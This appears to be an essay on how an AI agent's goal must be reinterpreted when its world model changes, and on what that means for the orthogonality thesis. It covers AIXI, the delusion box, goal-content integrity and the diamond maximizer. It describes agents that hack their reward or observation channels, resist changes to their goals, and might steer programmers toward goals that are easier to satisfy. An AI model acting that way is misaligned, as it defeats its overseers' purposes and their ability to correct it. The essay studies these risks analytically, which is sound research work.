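# Goal Reinterpretation When an Agent's World Model Changes, and What It Means for the Orthogonality Thesis

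## Final goals, world models and the orthogonality thesis

An agent understands its goal in terms of its model of the world. Goal reinterpretation is working out what the goal means in a new model, which the agent must do when it learns enough to replace the old model with a better one.

Suppose engineers build a machine and tell it to make as many paperclips as possible. Its first model of the world contains everyday objects such as wire, desks and paperclips, so it can count paperclips directly. Then it learns physics, and its new model contains quantum fields and their states but no entry for "paperclip". Some region of space holds a pattern of iron and carbon, but no equation defines which patterns qualify as paperclips or where a paperclip stops and the air begins. The machine now predicts the world far better than before, but it is unclear what it should make.

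The answer bears on the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what the agent ultimately wants. The paperclip machine is a stock example in discussions of the thesis, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the example works only if "make paperclips" still means something to the machine once it has become very intelligent. By then, it will presumably have learned that paperclips are not among the basic things the universe is made of.

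### Goals and the models that carry them

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Dung contrasts this with money in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, since people want money for what it buys. Decision theorists write a final goal as a utility function, a rule that assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip machine, the number could be the count of paperclips.

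The list of possible outcomes comes from the agent's world model, or ontology, which is its account of what exists and how it behaves. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) makes this dependence explicit by defining the agent's utility function as a map U: O₀ → ℝ, which assigns a real number to each state in O₀, the set of states that the agent's first model allows. If the agent comes to believe a different model, with a different set of states O₁, U is not defined for any state in O₁. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

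An ontology change occurs when an agent replaces its world model with one that has different basic objects. A machine that corrects its estimate of how many paperclips a warehouse holds has not undergone one, because its model still contains the same kinds of objects. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, which may not be among the basic objects of a quantum model. The example shows that someone has to translate the goal into the new model. It doesn't prove that translation fails, since physicists did carry temperature over into quantum theory. Designers face the same difficulty, called *ontology identification*, when they must load a goal into an agent whose representation of the world will later change in ways they did not foresee.

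### What the thesis claims

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On this view, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, a deliberately narrow definition. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether such a man is irrational, but the man could still plan superbly, which is enough to make him intelligent in the sense the thesis requires.

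Bostrom pictures a graph in which each point is a possible agent, with some qualifications. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds that the thesis is about which agents are possible and does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they chose.

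The graph shows which combinations of intelligence and final goal are possible, but not whether an agent's goal changes as it learns and becomes more intelligent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, except goals too complex for the agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense". A goal may therefore be possible at every level of intelligence and still not last in an agent that passes from one level to the next. The claim that an agent keeps the goal it was given at the start needs a separate argument.

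In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, distinguishes weak and strong forms of the thesis. The weak form claims that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted or inefficient, because pursuing an arbitrary goal is no harder than computing how to achieve it. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still take care of needs such as eating. If the strong form is true, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who want the money. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the reasoning using tiny titanium cubes. The machinery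 that lets one mind calculate how to produce cubes for pay could directly steer the actions of another mind.

The weak form is hard to refute because a critic must find a tractable goal that no possible agent of high intelligence could have. Armstrong points out that if such a goal existed, no pattern of training or evolutionary pressure could produce a capable agent with that goal, and a society that spent a million years and huge resources on building one would fail. The failure of a single design proves little. Yudkowsky himself grants that AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that cares only about functions of its sensory data, would be hard to rework into one that cares about diamonds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis separates intelligence from values absolutely, while evolved intelligence is value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs.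 That may well be true of organisms, but it does not refute the thesis, which also covers agents that did not evolve.

The strong form is easier to attack. To refute it, a critic would need only to show that an agent must have some defect in its self-reflection to go on wanting paperclips, and that the defect makes it worse at reasoning elsewhere. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues instead that among agents that compete and improve themselves, goals that involve intelligence itself would have a Darwinian advantage. Yudkowsky would also count it against the thesis if agents with goals other than benevolence had special difficulty with the question "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing U?" An ontology change might cause such difficulty. He also reports, with some caution about the wording, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability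 that only some tractable goals are stable under reflection in powerful, resource-limited systems.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro held that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. The usual argument for it is that an agent considering a change to its final goal predicts what would happen after the change and judges that future by the goal it has now. A successor with a different goal would do less for the present one, so the agent rejects the change. In Yudkowsky's illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he foresees the murders and objects to them now. Similarly, the chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) resists having its goal extended to checkers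 because it would then play less chess.

Bill Hibbard gave an early proof of the point in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), and Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, strengthened it. Their agent can rewrite its utility function at any step. At step t it values an action by

E[ uₜ(hₜ) + γ·uₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²·uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + … ],

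where each h is the history of actions and sensory inputs up to that step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the expectation takes into account how the rewritten agent would really behave. The function uₜ appears in every term: today's utility function judges the whole future. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which starts out optimal by this measure will make only modifications that leave its conduct optimal by the original goal.

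Other ways of computing value give other results. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens. An agent that scores each future by the utility function it will have by then makes the change. An agent that ignores how self-modification affects its later choices is indifferent to the change, and may damage itself by accident. Only an agent that foresees this effect and judges it by its present goal rejects the change, because its later self would play worse chess.

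Bostrom notes exceptions to goal-content integrity. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others can trust its promises, or discard part of a goal that is too unlikely to matter to justify the storage it takes up. There is also a dispute about how far rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even in agents whose desires are random, but this bias does not guarantee that they will preserve them. Wolfhart Totschnig goes further in attacking goal preservation, starting from the idea that an agent's understanding of its goal changes as it learns.

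### What the argument takes for granted

Every version of the argument requires the agent to apply its present goal to the futures it foresees. In the formula above, uₜ must return a number for each history. Everitt and colleagues guarantee this by defining utility functions over sequences of actions and percepts (the signals the agent receives), both drawn from fixed sets. Learning therefore changes which percepts the agent expects, but not the domain of its utility function. De Blanc had already noticed that defining goals this way avoids ontological crises, but he found it unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, for which percepts are only a proxy.

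A goal about paperclips has no such protection. Suppose the machine has accepted the new physics and must rewrite its goal in the new terms. It could define paperclips by function, as anything that can clip sheets of paper together, or by structure, as steel objects with the structure of the clips in its old records. Its successor would make a billion plastic clips under the functional definition, or a million steel ones under the structural definition. Each definition wins when its own standard is used to count the clips, by a billion to a million for function and a million to zero for structure. The old utility function cannot break the tie, because it ranges over the states of a model that the machine no longer believes and gives no score to either future. Goal-content integrity would protect whichever definition the machine adopted, but it provides no basis for choosing between them.

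Bostrom partly recognizes this. In a footnote citing de Blanc, he allows that an agent might change its goal representation to transpose it into a new ontology, and he distinguishes changes in people's goals from changes in how they interpret them. Whether a correct transposition exists for goals is the question at issue, though the word "transpose" suggests that one does. Armstrong also starts with goals that something can measure, and sets aside in a footnote the problem of how symbols are connected to the things they stand for. These omissions don't damage a thesis about which agents are possible, but a claim that goals persist depends mostly on the omitted step.

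### Four possible results

An ontology change can affect the paperclip machine's goal in one of four ways. In survival, the goal keeps its intended object, as when the machine recognises certain arrangements of iron atoms as the paperclips it was making all along. Attaching an old goal to objects in a new world model like this is called rebinding. In convergence, the machine moves to a target that many other agents also reach from quite different starting goals. In dissolution, the goal loses its object, like a chemist's goal of bottling phlogiston, the substance people once thought burning things released. In drift, the goal changes without moving toward a common target, so two machines that start with the same goal might end up with very different ones.

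| Result | Weak orthogonality | Strong orthogonality | Persistence of the starting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Stands | Stands if rebinding adds no difficulty of its own | Holds |
| Convergence | Fails only if no possible design escapes the common target | Fails if keeping another goal takes extra machinery | Fails, except for agents that began at the target |
| Dissolution | Stands for goals that the new model can express | Does not apply to a goal with no object | Fails |
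| Drift | Stands | Fails if holding a goal steady takes extra work | Fails |

Weak orthogonality is a claim about which agents can exist, so most of these arguments don't undermine it. Even if the goals of nearly every learning agent converged, one capable design that kept the goal of making paperclips would show that convergence isn't inevitable. Armstrong adds that a designer who knew about this tendency would try to prevent it, so anyone who believes convergence is inevitable must hold that all such efforts would fail.

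It is harder to say whether dissolution counts against the thesis. Yudkowsky never meant the thesis to cover impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and goals whose objects turn out not to exist might be excluded in the same way without weakening it. "Almost any final goal" would still fairly describe what remained if only a handful of goals dissolved. But if most goals that people can state in everyday terms dissolved, the thesis would be much less interesting, even though it would still be true of goals stated in the language of a finished physics.

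Armstrong objects to inferring goal convergence from goal drift, since goals that don't stay where designers put them could scatter instead of clustering. People sometimes confuse drift with convergence because in both cases the agent ends up wanting something its designers didn't intend. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis similarly allows goals to change as intelligence grows without converging. Scattered goals are consistent with weak orthogonality, because each drifting agent is at every moment an intelligent agent with some goal.

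The effect on strong orthogonality depends on whether some goals are harder to keep than others when an agent's model of physics changes. If paperclips are harder to keep as a goal than human welfare, Yudkowsky's own test counts against the thesis. If every goal is equally hard to keep, the strong form is false as he words it, because the agent faces a difficulty beyond working out which actions serve its goal, though that difficulty would give benevolence no advantage over paperclips.

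## AIXI and the delusion box: goals about what the agent observes

A designer can avoid ontological crises by giving an agent a goal about its own inputs. One example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its goal is to maximize a number that arrives with its sensory data, so the goal stays well defined even if AIXI's whole picture of the world changes. The drawback is that the goal doesn't depend on how the number is produced.

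### How AIXI chooses an action

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that exchanges signals with an environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent sends out an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a real number. In chess the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI is an agent of this kind that tries to collect as much reward as it can over a lifetime of m cycles.

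AIXI starts knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. Each program reads AIXI's actions and prints observations and rewards. AIXI drops a program as soon as its output disagrees with the actual inputs. It gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so simpler explanations count for more.

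AIXI then works out what rewards each surviving program predicts for each course of action, averages the predictions by weight, and takes the action with the highest average. Hutter writes the whole procedure in one line:

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here U is a universal computer that runs the programs, and a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards. The sums average over possible inputs. They alternate with the maximisations because AIXI receives each input before choosing its next action.

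For example, suppose AIXI has two cycles left and only two programs still fit its observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so they hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the total. Both predict a reward of 0.5 for doing nothing. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever, and the longer one predicts 0. Pulling the lever has an expected reward of 0.8 in this cycle, so AIXI pulls it. If no reward comes, AIXI drops the shorter program and does nothing in the last cycle.

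No real computer can run AIXI, though one could produce a series of guesses at its next action that eventually settles on the right one. The weights also depend on the choice of U, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives two examples of weightings that make AIXI misbehave drastically. Neither problem affects what AIXI is trying to maximise.

### Why a new hypothesis leaves the goal alone

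The two programs in the toy case could contain entirely different physics; one might simulate solid atoms and the other quantum fields. Hutter remarks that any ontology AIXI has is implicit in its programs. When the evidence eliminates one program and another replaces it, AIXI may have undergone as complete an ontology change as any agent could. But every program has to print rewards in the same format, so the bracket [rₖ + … + rₘ] in the formula means the same thing before and after the change, and AIXI doesn't have to translate its goal.

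This holds for goals other than reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and percepts, and show that an optimal policy still exists. Continuity means, roughly, that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. Waiting one more step always gives slightly more utility, but an agent that waits forever gets none.

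Their result supports the orthogonality thesis, and seems to support even its strong form, at least for ideal agents with goals about their own histories. The same learning and planning procedure works for every continuous goal of this kind, so an unusual goal adds no difficulty beyond computing its utility function. But the result doesn't show how to write a utility function for anything outside the agent. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth doubts that it is easy to write a utility function that is both safe and useful, and says the paper doesn't directly address that problem.

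### The delusion box

In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen points out that AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, so given the chance it would hack its input channel instead of making good things happen. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres through a wire. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

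*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models the problem formally with a "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action on the world with a short program that the box applies to the incoming observation. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything. Ring and Orseau compared four agents that learn in the same way as AIXI but differ in what they value.

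| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal among its inputs | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Yes, to feed itself a predictable series |
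| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Not consistently |

A reinforcement-learning agent, of which AIXI is a special case, will use the delusion box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum reward is 1. If it tries to use the box, it expects a reward of at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the maximum reward if there is no box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box will use it once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and for an agent that expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

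The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations and lose that ability. The knowledge-seeking agent does better by not using the delusion box, because it learns little about which environment it is in from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these claims but don't claim to have fully proved them all, and their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent is for a version that already knows its true environment.

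The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also a function of its history, so defining a goal over histories does not by itself lead to self-deception. Self-deception becomes a problem when the box can easily produce a high-scoring history. However, giving an agent a desire for knowledge does not help a designer who wants diamonds.

Hutter thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because it would then die and lose its long-term reward, though he referred readers to related work by Ring and Orseau. The second half of their paper considers mortality by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The risk of death would thus make AIXI careful about when to use the box, but it wouldn't make AIXI pursue the task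 its designers had in mind.

### A diamond or a picture of one

Suppose a machine has a camera and time for one project. It can try to build a diamond in front of the camera, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and the camera will then show a diamond if and only if there is one. Or it can tape a photograph of a diamond over the lens, which makes no diamond but gives the machine a picture of one with probability 0.999.

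Suppose the machine has an observation-based goal, with a utility of 1 if the camera reports a diamond and 0 otherwise. Building a diamond has an expected utility of 0.9 and covering the lens has 0.999, so the machine covers the lens. With a world-based goal, the machine gets a utility of 1 only if a diamond exists. Building still has an expected utility of 0.9, but covering the lens now has 0, so the machine builds. A designer could get the machine with the observation-based goal to build by raising the success rate of building above 0.999, but it would go back to covering the lens if it found a way to do so that was more reliable than building.

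If both machines now learn a new physics, the first has the advantage. It can recognise the pattern of pixels that makes up a picture of a diamond, whatever it believes about matter. The second machine cannot calculate its expected utilities until it has worked out which states of the quantum fields are diamonds. A designer who chooses the observation-based goal avoids that translation, but the machine can then achieve its goal without making any diamonds.

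### Where the inputs begin

Observation-based goals can sometimes need reinterpretation too. AIXI's definition fixes the set of possible percepts in advance, but engineers can replace a real machine's sensors. Suppose a new camera also records infrared and sends its images in a different format. The old utility function doesn't score these images, so the machine faces a small ontological crisis. This crisis is probably easier to resolve than one about diamonds, because the machine could convert each new image to the old format and ignore the infrared. Someone still has to decide that this conversion preserves the goal.

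The machine also needs a definition of which signals count as its inputs. In Ring and Orseau's model, the signal goes from the world to the box and from the box to the agent, and utility depends on what comes out of the box. If utility depended on what went into the box, reprogramming the box would gain the agent nothing and deprive it of information. A real signal passes through a lens, a sensor, a cable and a memory chip, and the machine could tamper with it at any of these stages. Whether tampering increases utility depends on the stage at which the goal applies.

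AIXI never has to choose a stage, because it doesn't model itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI cannot even form an accurate hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses are all programs of a certain computable kind, and AIXI itself is not computable in that sense.

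Wyeth and Hutter also study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, the variant's predictions can fail even when the environment just copies each action back as the next percept. They don't know whether the variant's own choices would ever cause such a failure. They also mention a more radical model, by Orseau and Ring, in which the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe. An agent that understood itself this way would have to find its inputs among the other bits before it could pursue a goal about them, much like having to find diamonds among quantum fields.

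Even if its sensors are permanent, AIXI must also decide what the end of a program's output means, because some of the programs it considers stop printing after a while and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Wyeth and Hutter compare two readings in *Value Under Ignorance*. In the usual reading, the end of the output is the agent's death, and no more reward follows. In the other, the program makes no prediction about what comes next, and the agent prepares for the worst future that its set of percepts allows.

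The difference can reverse a decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each time the agent chooses action 2, the output has a one-half chance of stopping before the reward arrives. If stopping means death, always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 1. On the second reading, the worst reward the agent could receive at any later step is 1, because the environment's only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that this raises the value of action 2, and the sum for always choosing it comes to 4/3. The agent should now choose action 2, although neither its goal nor its evidence has changed.

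### Goals about a learned model

Hibbard tried to combine the two kinds of goal. His main proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* is that the agent should first infer a model of its environment and then compute utility from the state of the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He can neither see nor hear them, but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model and not about his present sensations. In symbols, the agent finds the most probable model q₀ given its history h, and then calculates

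u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u_{q₀}(h, z),

where each z is a possible history of the model's hidden states.

One of his examples includes a simple delusion box. The environment contains a true-or-false variable s, whose value is redrawn at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted s. If it watches s, it can be right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of s and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves them alone. Similarly, covering the lens would be a mistake for the diamond machine, because it would no longer know whether its efforts were producing diamonds.

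Hibbard offers two such examples but no general proof. He notes an exception for an agent that has learned an accurate model of a fully predictable world, which gains nothing by continuing to observe it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) supports his main point and finds that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state of the world has no incentive to delude itself. But an agent that is still learning which utility function is right may have an incentive to shift the evidence towards functions that are easier to satisfy. A machine that asked its programmers what "diamond" means in the new physics could have the same incentive, and might steer them towards a definition that includes gravel.

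Hibbard's agent starts without a model, so its designer cannot point to a diamond inside one and instead supplies a specification, which might include text, images or tables of numbers. An algorithm then searches the learned model for a structure that matches the specification. In the example above, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", and it matches s. Hibbard accepts that a specification may have no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in case a later model contains one. He also expects that the match may change as the model does, which is rebinding, and assumes that someone will supply an algorithm for it. His own specification would probably survive a change of physics, because it identifies s by its connection to the agent's sensors. Another of his examples, "John Smith is healthy", requires the algorithm to recognise a person and his health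 in a model whose form nobody knows in advance.

The proposal also makes a bad translation harder to notice. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent infers its model from its entire history, so a utility function based on the model is also a function of that history. Its domain therefore stays the same when the model changes, and De Blanc's crisis never occurs in its original form. But the score of a given history now depends on what the algorithm matches. If the model's physics changes, the algorithm might match "paperclip" to something that no one would call a paperclip, and the utility function would still return numbers.

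### Utilities on propositions

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) questions whether an agent needs to score complete states of the world. In the view Demski questions, which he calls "reductive utility", a possible world is a full configuration of the universe's basic stuff, and a utility function computes a number from it. If the basic stuff is quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the utility function has to include a beauty detector that works on quarks. A discovery in physics then forces someone to rebuild the detector.

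Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who developed it in the 1960s. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, an agent assigns a probability and a desirability directly to propositions, such as "there is a diamond on the table". It never has to specify a complete world in which the proposition is true. Tables and quarks have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience. The main constraint is an averaging rule. If X and Y cannot both be true, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

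U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates the rule with museums. If you prefer one museum to another, the prospect of visiting one or the other should rank between them.

The framework lets the diamond machine keep "there is a diamond" among its propositions when it adopts quantum theory, without first working out the proposition's value from the states of fields. It also lets the machine hold beliefs and preferences about itself, an advantage that *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* emphasises. "My camera shows a diamond" and "there is a diamond" are separate propositions and can have different desirabilities, so the machine can prefer not to cover its lens.

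A reviewer writing below Demski's post agrees that the ontology problem is real, but finds only a hint of a solution in the framework. A complete solution would have to explain what language the agent builds its propositions in and how observations change the desirability of those propositions. The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents as part of the physical world that keeps utility functions, although it has its own caveats, mainly a restriction called the monotonicity principle.

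Another invented example shows that the averaging rule can leave the new desirabilities undecided. Suppose the machine gives "there is a diamond" a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.4. It then distinguishes for the first time between there being a diamond in a world of solid atoms, with probability 0.1, and there being a diamond in a world of quantum fields, with probability 0.3. The rule requires their desirabilities, x and y, to satisfy (0.1x + 0.3y)/0.4 = 10. The machine could set both to 10, or it could set x to 40 and y to 0. If experiments then confirm the quantum theory, a diamond has a desirability of 10 under the first choice and 0 under the second. Both choices obey the rule and agree with everything the machine wanted before it learned the new physics.

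## The diamond maximizer: finding an old goal in a new physics

An agent that wants diamonds, and not just pictures of diamonds, has to find them in its model of the world. Yudkowsky posed this problem in 2015 on Arbital, a reference website he had started. *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of writing a program that, given an impossibly large computer, would turn as much of the universe as it could into diamond. When Yudkowsky wrote the page, no one knew how to write such a program, so the difficulty isn't just a shortage of computing power.

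Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems to have an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any atom with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, measured by a clock that travels with each atom. A program for maximising human welfare might go wrong because "welfare" is vague. Vagueness wouldn't explain a failure to maximise diamond, so the fault would probably lie in the connection between the goal and the agent's world model.

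The simplest version of the problem also assumes that the agent's computer interacts with the world only through its inputs and outputs, and that the agent never has to reason about itself or about rivals like itself. Even then, according to Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, the programmers might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there could be something beneath quarks. Or they might know exactly what diamonds are but not how the agent's model represents them.

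### Programs without labels

The output of each program AIXI considers has to match the data from its camera, but AIXI's definition doesn't specify what anything else in the program means. A program might contain a map of every atom on Earth in a format that nobody can read, so a designer who wanted AIXI to maximise diamond wouldn't know which parts of the program to count as diamond.

The programs could also be much stranger than a map. Arbital describes one that simulates a large universe, finds a superintelligent civilization there and gets it to predict AIXI's inputs. To extract the amount of diamond around AIXI, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization and read its thoughts. This would work only if the civilization had a concept of diamond and had already worked out how much diamond there was outside the simulation.

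Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, generalize this problem by asking how someone can identify, inside a world model, the ontology in which a goal is stated. They note that locating atoms in a program that models atomic physics is very different from locating them in one that models quantum physics. They also ask which types of world model make the task possible at all, which suggests that a designer might do better to choose the type of model in advance.

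### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital tries this with an agent called AIXI-atomic, whose programmers live around 1900 and know about atoms but not nuclei. Every hypothesis the agent can consider describes a universe of classical atoms in the same format, which gives each atom a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four other type-6 atoms. Because all hypotheses share this format, the agent can compute the count for any future it considers.

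Classical physics couldn't explain everything people had already observed, so the programmers add whatever rules they need to reproduce the rest. They also need to give the agent a fixed rule that converts simulated light on its webcam into the data the agent should expect.

AIXI-atomic then runs in the real universe and sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus or a quantum field, but a computer made of classical atoms can simulate quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data is now that an enormous computer of this kind is simulating a quantum world and controlling what the webcam shows. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe that it thinks contains this computer. As far as it can tell, a real diamond on the desk in front of it is only an entry in the computer's memory. The Arbital article says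 it isn't obvious what the agent would do.

One might try to fix the agent by letting it believe in universes made of quarks. This makes no difference if its utility function still finds no type-6 atoms in them and returns the same number, c, whatever happens there. Let A be the set of atomic universes and Q the set of quark universes. If P(w) is the probability of universe w, and U(w, a) is the utility the agent expects there from action a, the action's expected utility is

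Σ_{w in A} P(w)·U(w, a) + c·P(Q).

The agent's actions can't change which laws of physics hold, so the last term is the same for every action and can't affect the choice. If the agent instead gives quark universes zero probability, the last term disappears and the probabilities of the atomic universes all grow by the same factor, 1/P(A), which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An agent that can't believe in quarks will therefore behave the same as one that doesn't care what happens in a quark universe.

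The result can be odd. Suppose that after the experiments the agent gives quark universes a probability of 99.9999% and a utility of 0, and gives the remaining 0.0001% to an atomic universe containing the giant computer. One plan would produce a billion tonnes of diamond, but only if the world is made of quarks. Another would produce a single gram, but only in the atomic universe. If a gram is worth one unit of utility, the first plan has an expected utility of 0 and the second 0.000001, so the agent chooses the second. It keeps working for the atomic universe, however improbable, because no other outcome has any value to it.

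### Whether the agent's goal has changed

A good objection to using AIXI-atomic as an example of goal reinterpretation is that it never abandons its ontology. Its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its utility function are both about classical atoms. When the evidence becomes strange, it either predicts badly or explains the evidence in terms of atoms, and its utility function applies as before. The agent de Blanc describes, by contrast, does replace its ontology.

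The objection is correct, and it makes the example more favourable to the orthogonality thesis than it first appears. AIXI-atomic wants diamonds made of fundamental carbon throughout. Its programmers are disappointed because they wanted something else and didn't notice the difference in 1900. The agent's peculiar goal also doesn't make it much worse at prediction. Its hypothesis has to describe a computer made of atoms, which adds a fixed amount to the hypothesis's length, but with enough data the hypothesis should predict about as well as ordinary quantum theory.

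However, AIXI-atomic can do this only because it has unlimited computing power. An agent on a real computer couldn't predict a chemical reaction by simulating, atom by atom, a machine that simulates the reaction. It would do much better to adopt the quantum theory directly, but then its old utility function would no longer apply, and it would face the problem that AIXI-atomic avoids.

### From carbon atoms to six protons

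Most people would consider it common sense for such an agent to conclude that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along, and that bonds between atoms were shared electrons. The agent could then count six-proton nuclei that share electrons with four others. This is rebinding, and Arbital reports no candidate for a general formula that would make an agent do it.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* offers a default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, you should value Y as you valued X. Suppose people cared about warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this rule, they should accept that warm water is as warm as it ever was and go on wanting it, rather than despair because the universe contains no fundamental heat.

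But an agent could reject the rule without being incoherent. Arbital compares an agent that has come to value the motion of particles with one that has stopped caring about warmth altogether. Each is content with its values and doesn't want the other's, so a confused agent can't decide which to become just by trying to be consistent. The argument for keeping warmth appeals to the human intuition that it's a bit silly to end up valuing nothing because the world has an unexpected structure. A diamond maximizer may not share that intuition. It could conclude that quantum physics had shown diamonds not to exist, and give up its goal even when a sensible rebinding was available, without making any mistake in logic or planning.

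The rule is also incomplete, because X may correspond to more than one Y. For example, people might value the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers as one thing, then discover that the two have different physical causes. They could go on valuing both, or the discovery might change how they felt about one of them.

In another of Arbital's examples, someone believes the old theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and decides that caloric is what makes warmth good. When they learn that the theory is false, they can go back to valuing warmth as they did before they heard of caloric, instead of looking for the nearest thing to a fluid. A diamond maximizer can't do this if its entire goal is a definition written by its programmers, because it has no earlier preference to go back to.

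### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

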